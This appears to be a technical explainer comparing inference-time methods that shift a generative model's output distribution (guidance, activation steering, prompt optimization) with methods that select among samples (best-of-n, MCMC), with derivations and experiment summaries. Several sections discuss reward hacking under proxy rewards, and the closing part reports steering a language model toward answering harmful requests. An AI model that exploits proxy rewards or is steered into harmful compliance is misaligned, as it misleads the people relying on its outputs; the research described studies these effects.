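# Shifting a model's output distribution versus selecting among its samples at inference

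## Two ways to change what a model produces

A generative model learns from a large collection of text, images or other data and then produces new examples of the same kind. Language models write text, and diffusion models turn random noise into pictures. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A developer can still change its outputs in two ways at inference, the stage at which the trained model responds to requests. The first is to change the generation process so that the model draws its outputs from a different distribution. The second is to leave that process alone, draw several outputs and keep the one that scores best.

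### The model as a distribution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. For a given prompt, p(y) is the probability of an output y. Sampling means drawing one y at random according to p, so asking twice for a two-line poem about rain can produce two different poems.

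A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many small steps, and its output is also a random draw, from a distribution over images. In this report, "base model" means the trained model before any intervention at inference, even if it has already been fine-tuned extensively.

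Most language models have a temperature setting, T, that changes the probabilities used to choose each token. At each step the network produces a raw score for every token. These scores are divided by T, and softmax then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. T = 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, and T = 0 stands for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traces the idea to work from 1985.

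Temperature is a crude tool because it favors whatever is already probable, good or bad. Some commercial products are also removing developers' control over it. Developers who use Anthropic's newest models must leave it unset, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and the earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts only a value of 1.0 on Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model card. Outside developers can still rewrite the prompt and choose among samples.

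### Rewards and distance

To call one output better than another, someone has to score them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which a computer can calculate and optimize, from the true reward, which is the quality people want. For a program written by a model, the proxy reward might be the share of tests it passes, and the true reward whether it does its job. The two can differ because the tests check only some of the requirements. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that the true reward is an idealization, which researchers estimate with imperfect methods such as independent tests or expert review. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays flat or falls.

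The other quantity needed is a measure of how far a method has moved the outputs away from the base model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

Here q is the new distribution, p is the base model, and the sum runs over all outputs. The divergence is measured in nats. If the base model answers "yes" and "no" equally often and a method moves it to 90% "yes", the divergence is 0.37 nats. Moving it to "yes" every time raises the divergence to 0.69. Making a one-in-a-hundred output certain gives 4.6, and putting any probability on an output that the base model could never produce makes the divergence infinite. KL divergence does not measure quality, so a change that makes outputs much worse can have the same divergence as one that makes them much better.

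### Shifting methods and selection methods

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use extra computation at inference. A developer can add tokens to the prompt, which shifts the distribution the model generates from, or can sample several candidates from the standard model and perform "surgery" on them. The same division applies to a wider range of methods.

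A shifting method changes the distribution from which the model generates. Guidance does this by correcting each generation step toward a condition, such as a caption, or toward a higher reward. It comes from diffusion models, and *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes two versions of it as the classical examples of inference-time alignment: classifier guidance, which gets the correction from a separate classifier, and classifier-free guidance, which gets it from the generative model itself. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, while it generates. Prompt optimization automatically searches for an instruction that raises a score. It leaves the network unchanged but shifts the distribution by conditioning the model on different words.

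A selection method leaves the model unchanged and selects among its samples. The simplest is filtering, which discards unacceptable outputs and draws again. Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) repeatedly proposes a sample and accepts or rejects it, so that the distribution of samples approaches a chosen target.

Selection methods change the distribution of what the user gets, just as shifting methods do. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) formalizes this by treating an inference-time method as a map from one distribution to another, with best-of-n and MCMC among the cases. For example, if the base model gives a worthless answer half the time, best-of-2 returns one only when both draws are worthless, which is a quarter of the time. The two families differ in whether the candidates come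 from the unaltered model.

Selection can return only what the base model samples, so the number of draws limits it in practice. Wahi points out that a softmax model gives some positive probability to every allowed sequence, which means selection could in principle return any of them. But an output with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear among a hundred samples, while a well-chosen change of prompt might make it common.

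Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can combine both approaches. It grows several partial outputs in parallel and replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) formulates SMC so that the designer can choose the distribution that extends each partial output, and a weight corrects for the choice. SMC only selects among partial outputs if the base model extends them, but it also shifts the distribution if an altered model does. Developers also combine the two approaches directly, for instance by generating several images with guidance and keeping the best one.

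### The target both families approximate

A sensible aim is to get as much reward as possible without straying too far from the base model. In symbols, look for the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[r(y)] − KL(q‖p) / λ

where r is the reward and E_q is the average over outputs from q. The positive number λ sets the exchange rate: each nat of divergence has to earn at least 1/λ in reward. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

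−(1/λ) Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / [p(y) exp(λr(y))] )

The product in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over outputs, except that it adds up to some number Z = Σ p(y) exp(λr(y)) instead of 1. Dividing by Z repairs this and defines the tilted distribution:

p_λ(y) = p(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z

With that substitution the whole objective becomes

(ln Z)/λ − KL(q‖p_λ)/λ

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when q equals p_λ, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Korbak and colleagues derive the same formula as a case of Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(λr) as the evidence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the result to information theory papers from 1966 and 1975.

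At λ = 0, the tilted distribution is the base model. As λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce. Korbak and colleagues stress that without the KL term, the optimum is a model that always produces the single highest-scoring sequence, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

Wahi illustrates the arithmetic with a toy model that has five possible outputs. The first four columns below give his setup, and the last two follow from the definitions.

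| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability under best-of-2 | Probability under the tilt, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.390 | 0.323 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

Tilting with λ = 2 raises the average proxy reward from 0.30 to 0.53, with a KL divergence of 0.23 nats from the original distribution. Best-of-2 reaches 0.47 at 0.141 nats. A tilt with λ near 1.5 reaches the same reward at 0.133 nats, so best-of-2 is close to the optimal tradeoff here, but slightly worse. Output e has almost no value under the true reward, yet tilting triples its probability because the tilt depends only on the proxy.

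### Why nobody can sample from it directly

With five possible outputs, Z is a sum of five terms. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and Z has a term for each.

Generating token by token does not avoid this problem. Khalaf and colleagues write out the probability of a single next token under the tilt, and its denominator sums over every possible continuation of the text so far. Because the reward belongs to the finished output, deciding how much to favor a token requires knowing what rewards the texts that continue from it tend to receive.

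Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, define that missing quantity, the value of a partial text, as the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over all the ways the base model might finish the text, with λ included in the reward. Given exact values for every partial text, one could sample from the tilt by multiplying each next-token probability by exp(value after the token − value before it), drawing a token, and repeating. The work would grow only in proportion to the length of the text, but exact values are typically intractable to compute. The same obstacle arises in diffusion models. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) expresses the required correction at each denoising step as the gradient of the same kind of look-ahead average, taken over the finished images that could come from the current noisy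 one.

Some results suggest that a clever algorithm cannot always avoid the sum. Zhu and Lu prove that without scores for partial outputs, the computation needed to sample from a tilted language model can grow exponentially with the number of reasoning steps. For diffusion models, *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) shows that exact tilting is intractable in general, even for a reward that only penalizes squared size along one direction. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for some quadratic rewards of the opposite sign, so the difficulty depends on the reward's shape as well as the number of outputs.

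### How the approximations differ

Practical methods therefore settle for an approximation, and much of the difference between the families comes from what they approximate.

Guidance estimates the look-ahead average and uses the estimate to steer generation. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, study the common practice of estimating this average from a few guessed endings, often just one. In the simple cases they can solve exactly, the guided samples bunch too tightly and move too far toward high reward. The guidance also fails to move samples to a distant cluster of better outputs. Each step introduces this kind of error, and the errors accumulate in the final image.

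Selection replaces the sum that is impossible to compute with a sum over the n outputs it has drawn. For example, soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(λr). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes this as importance sampling, a standard way of estimating one distribution from samples of another. It needs only base samples and their rewards. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the divergence of soft best-of-n from the tilted distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Weighting can't help if none of the n outputs is good.

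The comparison with the tilt is looser for activation steering and prompt optimization, because neither a steering vector's strength nor a prompt's wording comes with a formula that relates it to λ. Wahi models prompts as a restricted kind of tilting in his toy example but does not claim that real prompts behave that way. The tilted distribution is still a benchmark for these methods, because it gives the highest reward achievable at any given divergence.

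Approximating a target distribution well does not help if the target is bad. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a distribution that does not capture what people want and failing to sample from the chosen distribution. Output e in the table is an example of the first failure, and a perfect sampler would return it more often because the chosen distribution favors it.

In practice, the two families differ in diversity, calibration, compute and reward exploitation. Diversity is how varied the outputs for one prompt remain, for instance whether ten requests for a picture of a doctor produce ten different people or the same person ten times. Calibration is how closely the probability of an answer matches how often it is right. If 70% of a model's samples give the same answer, that answer should be right about 70% of the time, and any method that changes the proportions can break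 this match. Compute is the number of model and reward function runs needed for each returned output, plus any search done beforehand for a prompt or a steering vector. Reward exploitation is how far the true reward falls behind the proxy reward as a developer optimizes the proxy more strongly, whether by drawing more samples or by increasing the guidance strength.

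## Guidance during generation

Guidance is the shifting method that most directly targets the tilted distribution, so in simple cases mathematicians can calculate exactly how far its output distribution is from that target. It is best known from diffusion models, but language models have a close counterpart.

### From noise to image

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images, from faint grain to complete static, and teaching a network to predict the noise they added. To generate an image, a program called the sampler starts from pure static and removes the noise gradually. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current picture. Removing all of that noise at once would give a rough guess at the finished image, which researchers call the clean estimate. The sampler moves only a small part of the way toward that guess, and the network then predicts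 again from the slightly cleaner picture. This repeats for a few dozen steps, until no noise remains.

The clean estimate is an average over all the finished images that the current picture could still become. Early on, those images differ greatly, so their average is a blur. Detail appears only in the late steps, when few possible images remain.

The predicted noise, with its sign flipped and its size divided by the noise level, approximates the score, ∇ log p_t(x), where x is the noisy picture and p_t is the distribution of pictures at noise level t. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, so the score gives the change to each pixel that would make the noisy picture more probable. All forms of guidance add something to the score.

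Samplers come in two main kinds. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at every step, while DDIM is deterministic given the starting noise. With correct scores and no guidance, both produce the same distribution of images.

### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). It needs a second network, a classifier that estimates the probability p_t(c|x) that a noisy picture x belongs to a class c, such as "malamute". At every step the sampler adds the classifier's gradient, multiplied by a strength w:

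guided score = ∇ log p_t(x|c) + w ∇ log p_t(c|x)

The first term already steers toward malamutes, because the diffusion model is conditioned on the class. The second term steers further, toward images that the classifier labels as malamutes with high probability.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raises two objections to classifier guidance. First, the classifier has to work on noisy images, so developers usually can't use an existing one. Second, following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image to fool a classifier. Since the standard measures of image quality also rely on classifiers, guided images might score well partly because they fool those classifiers.

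To do without the classifier, they replace the class label with a blank at random during training, so that one network learns to predict both with and without the label. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) then extrapolates from the unlabeled prediction through the labeled one:

guided score = ∇ log p_t(x) + γ [∇ log p_t(x|c) − ∇ log p_t(x)]

At γ = 1 this is ordinary generation from a label or caption. If the network predicts 0.40 for some pixel without the caption and 0.50 with it, then γ = 3 gives 0.70. By Bayes' rule the bracketed term equals ∇ log p_t(c|x), so the formula matches classifier guidance with γ = 1 + w and an implied classifier in place of a trained one. The match is only approximate in practice because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier.

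Both formulas suggest a target. If they held at every noise level down to zero, the finished images would seem to come from a distribution proportional to

p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ)

which is the same as p(x) p(c|x)^γ up to a constant. That is a tilted distribution with log p(c|x) as the reward and γ as λ. Descriptions of this kind are still common: Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, write that CFG tilts the conditional distribution toward a higher implicit reward. CFG does not in fact sample from this target.

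### Guiding text token by token

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a finite list, and a developer can adjust those probabilities during generation. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule, which multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by exp(β × V), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here V estimates the reward the finished text will receive if it continues with that token. For example, if the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and their estimated future rewards are 0.2 and 0.9, setting β = 2 makes the two probabilities almost equal.

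The estimate V comes from a value function, usually a smaller language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. To train it, developers generate many complete responses, score each with the reward model, and teach the value function to predict the final score from each partial response. Evaluating V for the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so many implementations evaluate it only for the base model's k most likely tokens. Liu and colleagues found that they could also apply the correction to blocks of several tokens without losing much.

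### Why exact guidance would work

With the right value function, both versions sample the tilted distribution exactly. For text, take the value of a partial text s as Golowich and colleagues define it, with λ written out:

V(s) = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λr(y)) | s]

and set β = λ. Before rescaling, the guided probability of the next token is then p(token|s) × exp(λV(s + token)). These terms add up to exp(λV(s)), because averaging over the next token and then over the rest of the text is the same as averaging over the whole continuation at once. Each guided probability is therefore

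p(token|s) × exp(λV(s + token) − λV(s))

Multiplying these factors along a complete text y cancels every intermediate value, because each appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The product is p(y) exp(λr(y)) divided by exp(λV(empty text)), and that divisor is the normalizing constant Z. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalent result in reinforcement learning terms.

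For images, let h_t(x) be the average of exp(λr) over the finished images that could have produced the noisy image x. Adding noise to the tilted distribution gives p_t(x) h_t(x), up to a constant. The score of this noisy distribution is ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x), so a sampler that adds ∇ log h_t to the usual score runs an ordinary diffusion process for the tilted distribution and produces samples from it.

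### Averaging the wrong thing

Both proofs depend on an average over every possible completion, which practical methods have to estimate. The diffusion samplers that Dandapanthula and Boffi study simulate k completions from the current image, average exp(λr) over them, and use the gradient of the logarithm of that average. Many methods instead calculate the reward of the clean estimate and differentiate it with respect to the noisy image, as Jeon and Kim describe. This requires no simulation, but the clean estimate is a blend of many images and may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

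With k = 1, there is only one ending to average over, so the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ times the slope of that ending's reward. Over many small steps the randomness evens out, and for a smooth reward the sampler follows λ times the slope of the average reward. The exact method follows the slope of the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. The two methods agree when all the endings score about the same and differ when the scores vary.

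Several methods for text deliberately make the same substitution, and Zhou and colleagues use a small example to show how it can go wrong. A model first chooses between a left branch and a right branch. The left always earns a reward of 0.1. The right earns 1 with probability 5% and otherwise 0, so its average is 0.05. Suppose the base model chooses each branch half the time, and λ = 10. Guidance by average reward multiplies the probability of left by e^1 and that of right by e^0.5, so it goes left 62% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as λ grows. The exact weights are 2.7 for left and about 1,100 for right, so exact guidance goes right 99.8% of the time and then nearly always takes the path that earns 1. The average reward doesn't account for guidance after the first choice, which can make the rare good path common.

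Zhou and colleagues' method trains a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, which gives the exact value for any λ. When the reward is simply whether a math answer is correct, the network only has to predict the probability that the base model will reach a correct answer from the current partial solution. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this method raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4%, at a KL divergence of 2.65. The older method, guidance by average reward, reached 77.8% at a divergence of 6.39. On the harder MATH problems, average-reward guidance lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.4% to 24.9%, while Zhou and colleagues' method raised it to 27.1%. Their method's accuracy gains over average-reward guidance are small, but on GSM8K it moved the model less than half as far from its original distribution.

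Even with a correct formula, guidance needs accurate value estimates. Liu and colleagues argue that value functions trained only on the base model's responses are least reliable on the better-than-usual partial texts that guidance steers into, which is where they matter most. They therefore generate new training responses with the guided model, retrain the value function, and repeat. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting dialogue beat the base model's 77.5% of the time. However, their training still fits an average reward, so it would not recover the exact value function even with unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues instead have the guided model write the beginning of a response and the base model finish it, which gives the average that the proof requires.

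### One peak: too far and too narrow

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the size of the error in a case with an exact solution. The base model draws a single number x from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ (here σ is the variance, not the standard deviation). The reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², which peaks at a.

The exact tilt multiplies one bell curve by another:

exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ) × exp(−λ(x − a)²)

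The result is again a bell curve. Its variance is σ/(1 + 2λσ), and its mean has moved a fraction 2λσ/(1 + 2λσ) of the way from μ to a. Guidance with one simulated ending also produces a bell curve, but its variance is σ exp(−2λσ) and its mean moves by the fraction

√(πλσ) exp(−λσ) erfi(√(λσ))

where erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard function found in mathematical software. The table follows from these formulas.

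| λσ | Variance kept, exact tilt | Variance kept, one-sample guidance | Mean's move toward the peak, exact tilt | Mean's move toward the peak, one-sample guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 82% | 17% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 50% | 72% |
| 1 | 33% | 14% | 67% | 108% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 80% | 128% |

Weak guidance is nearly exact. At λσ = 1, the one-sample version already overshoots the peak and keeps less than half the variance it should.

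The exact tilt maximizes the average reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence, so a higher reward is an improvement only if it outweighs the added divergence. Take μ = 0, σ = 1, a = 3 and λ = 1. The exact tilt has an average reward of −1.33 at a divergence of 2.2 nats. One-sample guidance raises the reward to −0.19, but at 5.8 nats. The reward rises by 1.15, less than the 3.6 needed to offset the extra 3.6 nats. The reward function is simple and the base model is perfect, so neither explains the worse result. Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that the approximation alone can produce reward hacking.

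Simulating more endings helps little. Using k endings instead of one provably moves the final samples by at most a constant times √(log k), so going from 8 endings to a million multiplies that limit by only 2.6. Guidance becomes exact with infinitely many endings, but it converges far too slowly to rely on.

Lowering λ doesn't fix this either, because no single value gives both the correct mean and the correct variance. For a target of λσ = 1, one-sample guidance run at λσ = 0.55 keeps one third of the variance, as it should, but moves the mean 77% of the way instead of 67%.

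The formulas suggest a better repair. At any moment, let m be the mean of the possible endings and σ_t their variance. The exact correction and the one-sample correction both pull m toward a, and the only difference is that the exact one divides the pull by 1 + 2λσ_t. Exact guidance is gentle while the outcome is still open and reaches full strength only at the end. Dandapanthula and Boffi put the missing factor back by changing the strength as generation proceeds:

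λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λσ_t)

They call this reward damping. With λ = σ = 1, the strength starts at a third of its nominal value, reaches half of it midway through and ends at the full value. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, damping recovers the exact tilt with one simulated ending per step. For real images nobody knows σ, so the user has to tune it by hand.

### Two peaks: the wrong hill

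Damping fixes the overshoot but not a separate failure. Suppose the base model's outputs form two well-separated clusters of equal size, one positive and one negative, with a reward of 0 for positive outputs and −R for negative ones. Under the exact tilt, an output is positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), which is 99.3% at λR = 5.

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that estimated guidance leads to the higher-reward cluster exactly half the time, for any number of simulated endings. The reward is flat within each cluster, so its slope is zero at every simulated ending. Guidance therefore adds nothing, and the starting noise determines which cluster the sample ends up in.

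Best-of-n does not need a slope because it can compare finished outputs. It fails only if all n runs land in the wrong cluster, so it picks an output from the right cluster with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation with a thousand groups of guided runs, the success rate was 74% for n = 2, 93% for n = 4 and 99.6% for n = 8, as the formula predicts. Best-of-n still does not sample from the tilted distribution. At λR = 5, both give the right cluster the same probability when n is about 7, and for larger n best-of-n favors that cluster more than the tilt would.

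The step-shaped reward is an extreme choice. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced it with a smooth bump centered in the positive half, guidance favored the correct cluster, and best-of-n strengthened the effect. But a reward that slopes noticeably only near its peak gives little guidance to samples far away. They trained a small model to produce points spread evenly over the dark squares of a checkerboard, and rewarded closeness to one spot. The exact tilt gathered the points there, with a total variance of 0.46. One-sample guidance left the variance at 1.93, and using eight simulated endings reduced it only to 1.40. The method can therefore leave samples too spread out when the distribution has many peaks, even though it concentrates them too tightly around a single peak.

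### The image experiments

To test whether these results hold for realistic images, Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Some rewards were deliberately crude, such as one that measured how blue an image was. In a portrait of a fox, strong guidance with this reward washed the orange out of the fur, while the damped version kept the fox orange and made its sweater and the background blue instead. Another reward measured brightness in the top right corner. Guidance raised it by removing the welder the prompt had asked for, but damped guidance kept the welder.

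They also used ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. One prompt described an archaeologist brushing paper talismans, and guidance produced an unnatural scene with no brush. Another asked for a scene split between a miner underground and a family dinner above, and guidance dropped the split. Damping restored the brush and the split. It generally matched or beat simulating eight endings, with an eighth of the computation per step. The evidence is mostly visual, with four images per setting, and the user had to choose the damping strength. The implementation also rescales the correction to a fixed length at every step, which the theory does not include.

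The test of choosing between clusters used a prompt for a roadside diner with a neon sign reading ECLIPSE DINER. The reward was a vision-language model's confidence that the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives the average confidence for one image and for the best of several, estimated from 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
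| One-sample guidance | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance with eight simulated endings | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

With one sample, the score fell on the reward that guidance was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but it looks more like a failure to optimize. Damping appears to help with a single image, although the margins of error overlap. With the best of 16 images, there is no real difference between the methods, and selection without reward guidance improves the score more than any form of guidance did for a single image.

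The theorems cover bell curves and mixtures of them, with quadratic or step-shaped rewards. Dandapanthula and Boffi found the same overshoot in simulations with a more complicated, two-peaked reward, where damping corrected only part of it. The mechanism is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the failures in FLUX.1, because learned reward models have flaws that could also cause them.

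### What classifier-free guidance really samples

CFG goes wrong for a related reason. Its nominal target is the base distribution tilted by p(c|x)^γ, so the exact correction would average p(c|x)^γ over the finished images that a noisy image could become. CFG averages p(c|x) and then raises the result to the power γ. The two are identical at γ = 1. At γ = 3, suppose one noisy image is equally likely to become a perfect match for the caption or a complete mismatch, while another can only become images that match with probability 0.5. CFG gives both a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125, but the exact weight for the first is 0.5, because half of its possible finished images match perfectly.

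In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) calculated the effect of guidance in a Gaussian example. The data are centered on zero, with variance 2 without the label and variance 1 with it. The nominal target has variance 2/(γ + 1), which is 0.50 at γ = 3. CFG gives 0.39 with the DDPM sampler and 0.25 with DDIM. At γ = 7, the target is 0.25, but DDPM gives 0.15 and DDIM gives 0.016. CFG therefore produces a narrower distribution than its nominal target, and how much narrower depends on the sampler, even though the choice of sampler makes no difference without guidance. In another example, with two separate clusters, the target is almost the same as the labeled cluster, but both samplers shift the samples away from it, and DDIM also makes their distribution lopsided.

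Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive what deterministic CFG samples in general. It is the nominal target multiplied by

exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) D(x))

where D(x) adds up the squared difference between the labeled and unlabeled scores along the path that leads to the image x, with a weight for the noise level. For γ above 1, images whose paths cross regions of strong disagreement become rarer than the target says they should be. The factor disappears at γ = 1. It also has no effect when the disagreement is the same everywhere, as with two bell curves that differ only in their means, and CFG then hits its target exactly. Real captions change much more than the mean. The standard settings also give noisy early steps far more influence on this factor than late ones, and Jiang and Ma propose a schedule for γ that evens this out.

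Two other analyses trace where the samples go instead. In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) model the images that fit a caption as several clusters of different sizes. In the early steps, guidance moves every sample toward an exaggerated version of the overall average, which lies nearer the larger clusters. Once the clusters separate, guidance does not move samples between them, but by then few samples can reach the smaller ones. In the last steps, it moves the samples within each cluster closer together. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solve a similar model exactly. In their solution, guidance amplifies each cluster's distinguishing features by a factor of γ and concentrates samples around the one image that the model would produce from a starting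 noise of zero. They also prove that this concentration has a limit, and found both effects in large image models.

CFG has nevertheless become standard in image generation, and hitting the nominal target might not improve it. Bradley and Nakkiran note that sampling at γ = 1, which in theory gives exactly the images that fit the caption, tends in practice to produce incoherent pictures that don't follow the prompt. They also show that CFG does involve sharpening, though γ does not measure its strength in the way the usual formula suggests. In the limit of very small steps, CFG with DDPM is the same as alternating an ordinary denoising step with a small random move toward a sharpened distribution at the current noise level, whose exponent is 2γ − 1 instead of γ.

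## Activation steering and prompt optimization

In activation steering and prompt optimization, a developer keeps a vector or an instruction because it worked on test examples. Neither method has a known target distribution, whereas guidance is designed to approximate one, even though the approximation can be inaccurate.

### How a steering vector works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of a few thousand numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write one layer as

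h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the list for a token, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from input to output that the layers read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

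Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. To find the direction for a trait such as flattery, developers usually compare texts that show the trait with texts that do not, and subtract the average activations at one layer:

v = (average h over target texts) − (average h over neutral texts)

Izawa and colleagues use a typical method. They write five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. Topic and grammar are much the same in both halves, so they mostly cancel in the subtraction, and what remains should be the trait.

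While the model generates, the developer adds the vector to the residual stream at that layer, usually for every token:

h ← h + αv

The coefficient α sets the steering strength. Zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value suppresses the trait. Developers find a good layer by trial and error. For most traits, Izawa and colleagues use layer 20 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B.

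The value of α means little outside its own setup. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) scales its vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two kinds of response. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) uses vectors of length one, and its best values of α were 2 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B but 30 to 35 for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

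The effect on the output is easiest to calculate for a vector added after the last layer. Leaving aside a normalization step, the model scores each token by taking the dot product of the residual stream and a fixed vector u for that token. Adding αv raises the score by α(u·v), so softmax multiplies the token's probability by exp(α u·v) and rescales. Token-by-token guidance also multiplies probabilities by an exponential, but its exponent estimates the reward of the finished text, while steering gives each token a fixed bonus whatever the context. Suppose u·v is 1 for one word and 0 for all others, and the word normally has a probability of 1%. Its probability rises to 7% at α = 2, 36% at α = 4 and 80% at α = 6, when the text is mostly that word.

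Developers therefore add the vector at a middle layer so that the remaining layers can adapt the change to the context, as Eshraghi and colleagues explain. However, the simple formula no longer holds for a vector added there.

### Why strong steering damages text

The usual explanation is that ordinary text produces activations in only a small part of the available space, often called the manifold of natural activations, and the later layers were trained only on activations from that region. A small change keeps the activations near this region, but a large one moves them to values that no text would have produced.

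*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives the example of questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the answers lie along a curved surface. Steering in a straight line from one answer to another moves the activations off that surface, and the model's output probabilities then follow a path far from its natural behavior. Steering along the surface moves the answer smoothly from each day to the next.

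That experiment supports the explanation for tidy concepts like weekdays. The explanation is less certain for open-ended text, and *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) offers it only as a possible cause of lost fluency. Izawa and colleagues propose a different cause, that a vector taken from the residual stream also amplifies features unrelated to the trait because the stream mixes everything the model has computed so far. They traced their six personas largely to three attention heads, which are parts of a single attention layer, and steering only those heads produced the same effect with much less loss of coherence. The two explanations are compatible, since a vector full of irrelevant features would also push activations into unnatural combinations.

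The damage from steering can be sudden. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B answered 313 harmful requests while steered toward harmful behavior, and a judge model scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100.

| Strength α | Answers scoring above 50 for coherence | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | not given |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

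At α = 1, the text stayed coherent but the behavior barely changed, and only one answer was both harmful and coherent. This was a harsh test because it added the vectors to sixteen layers at once.

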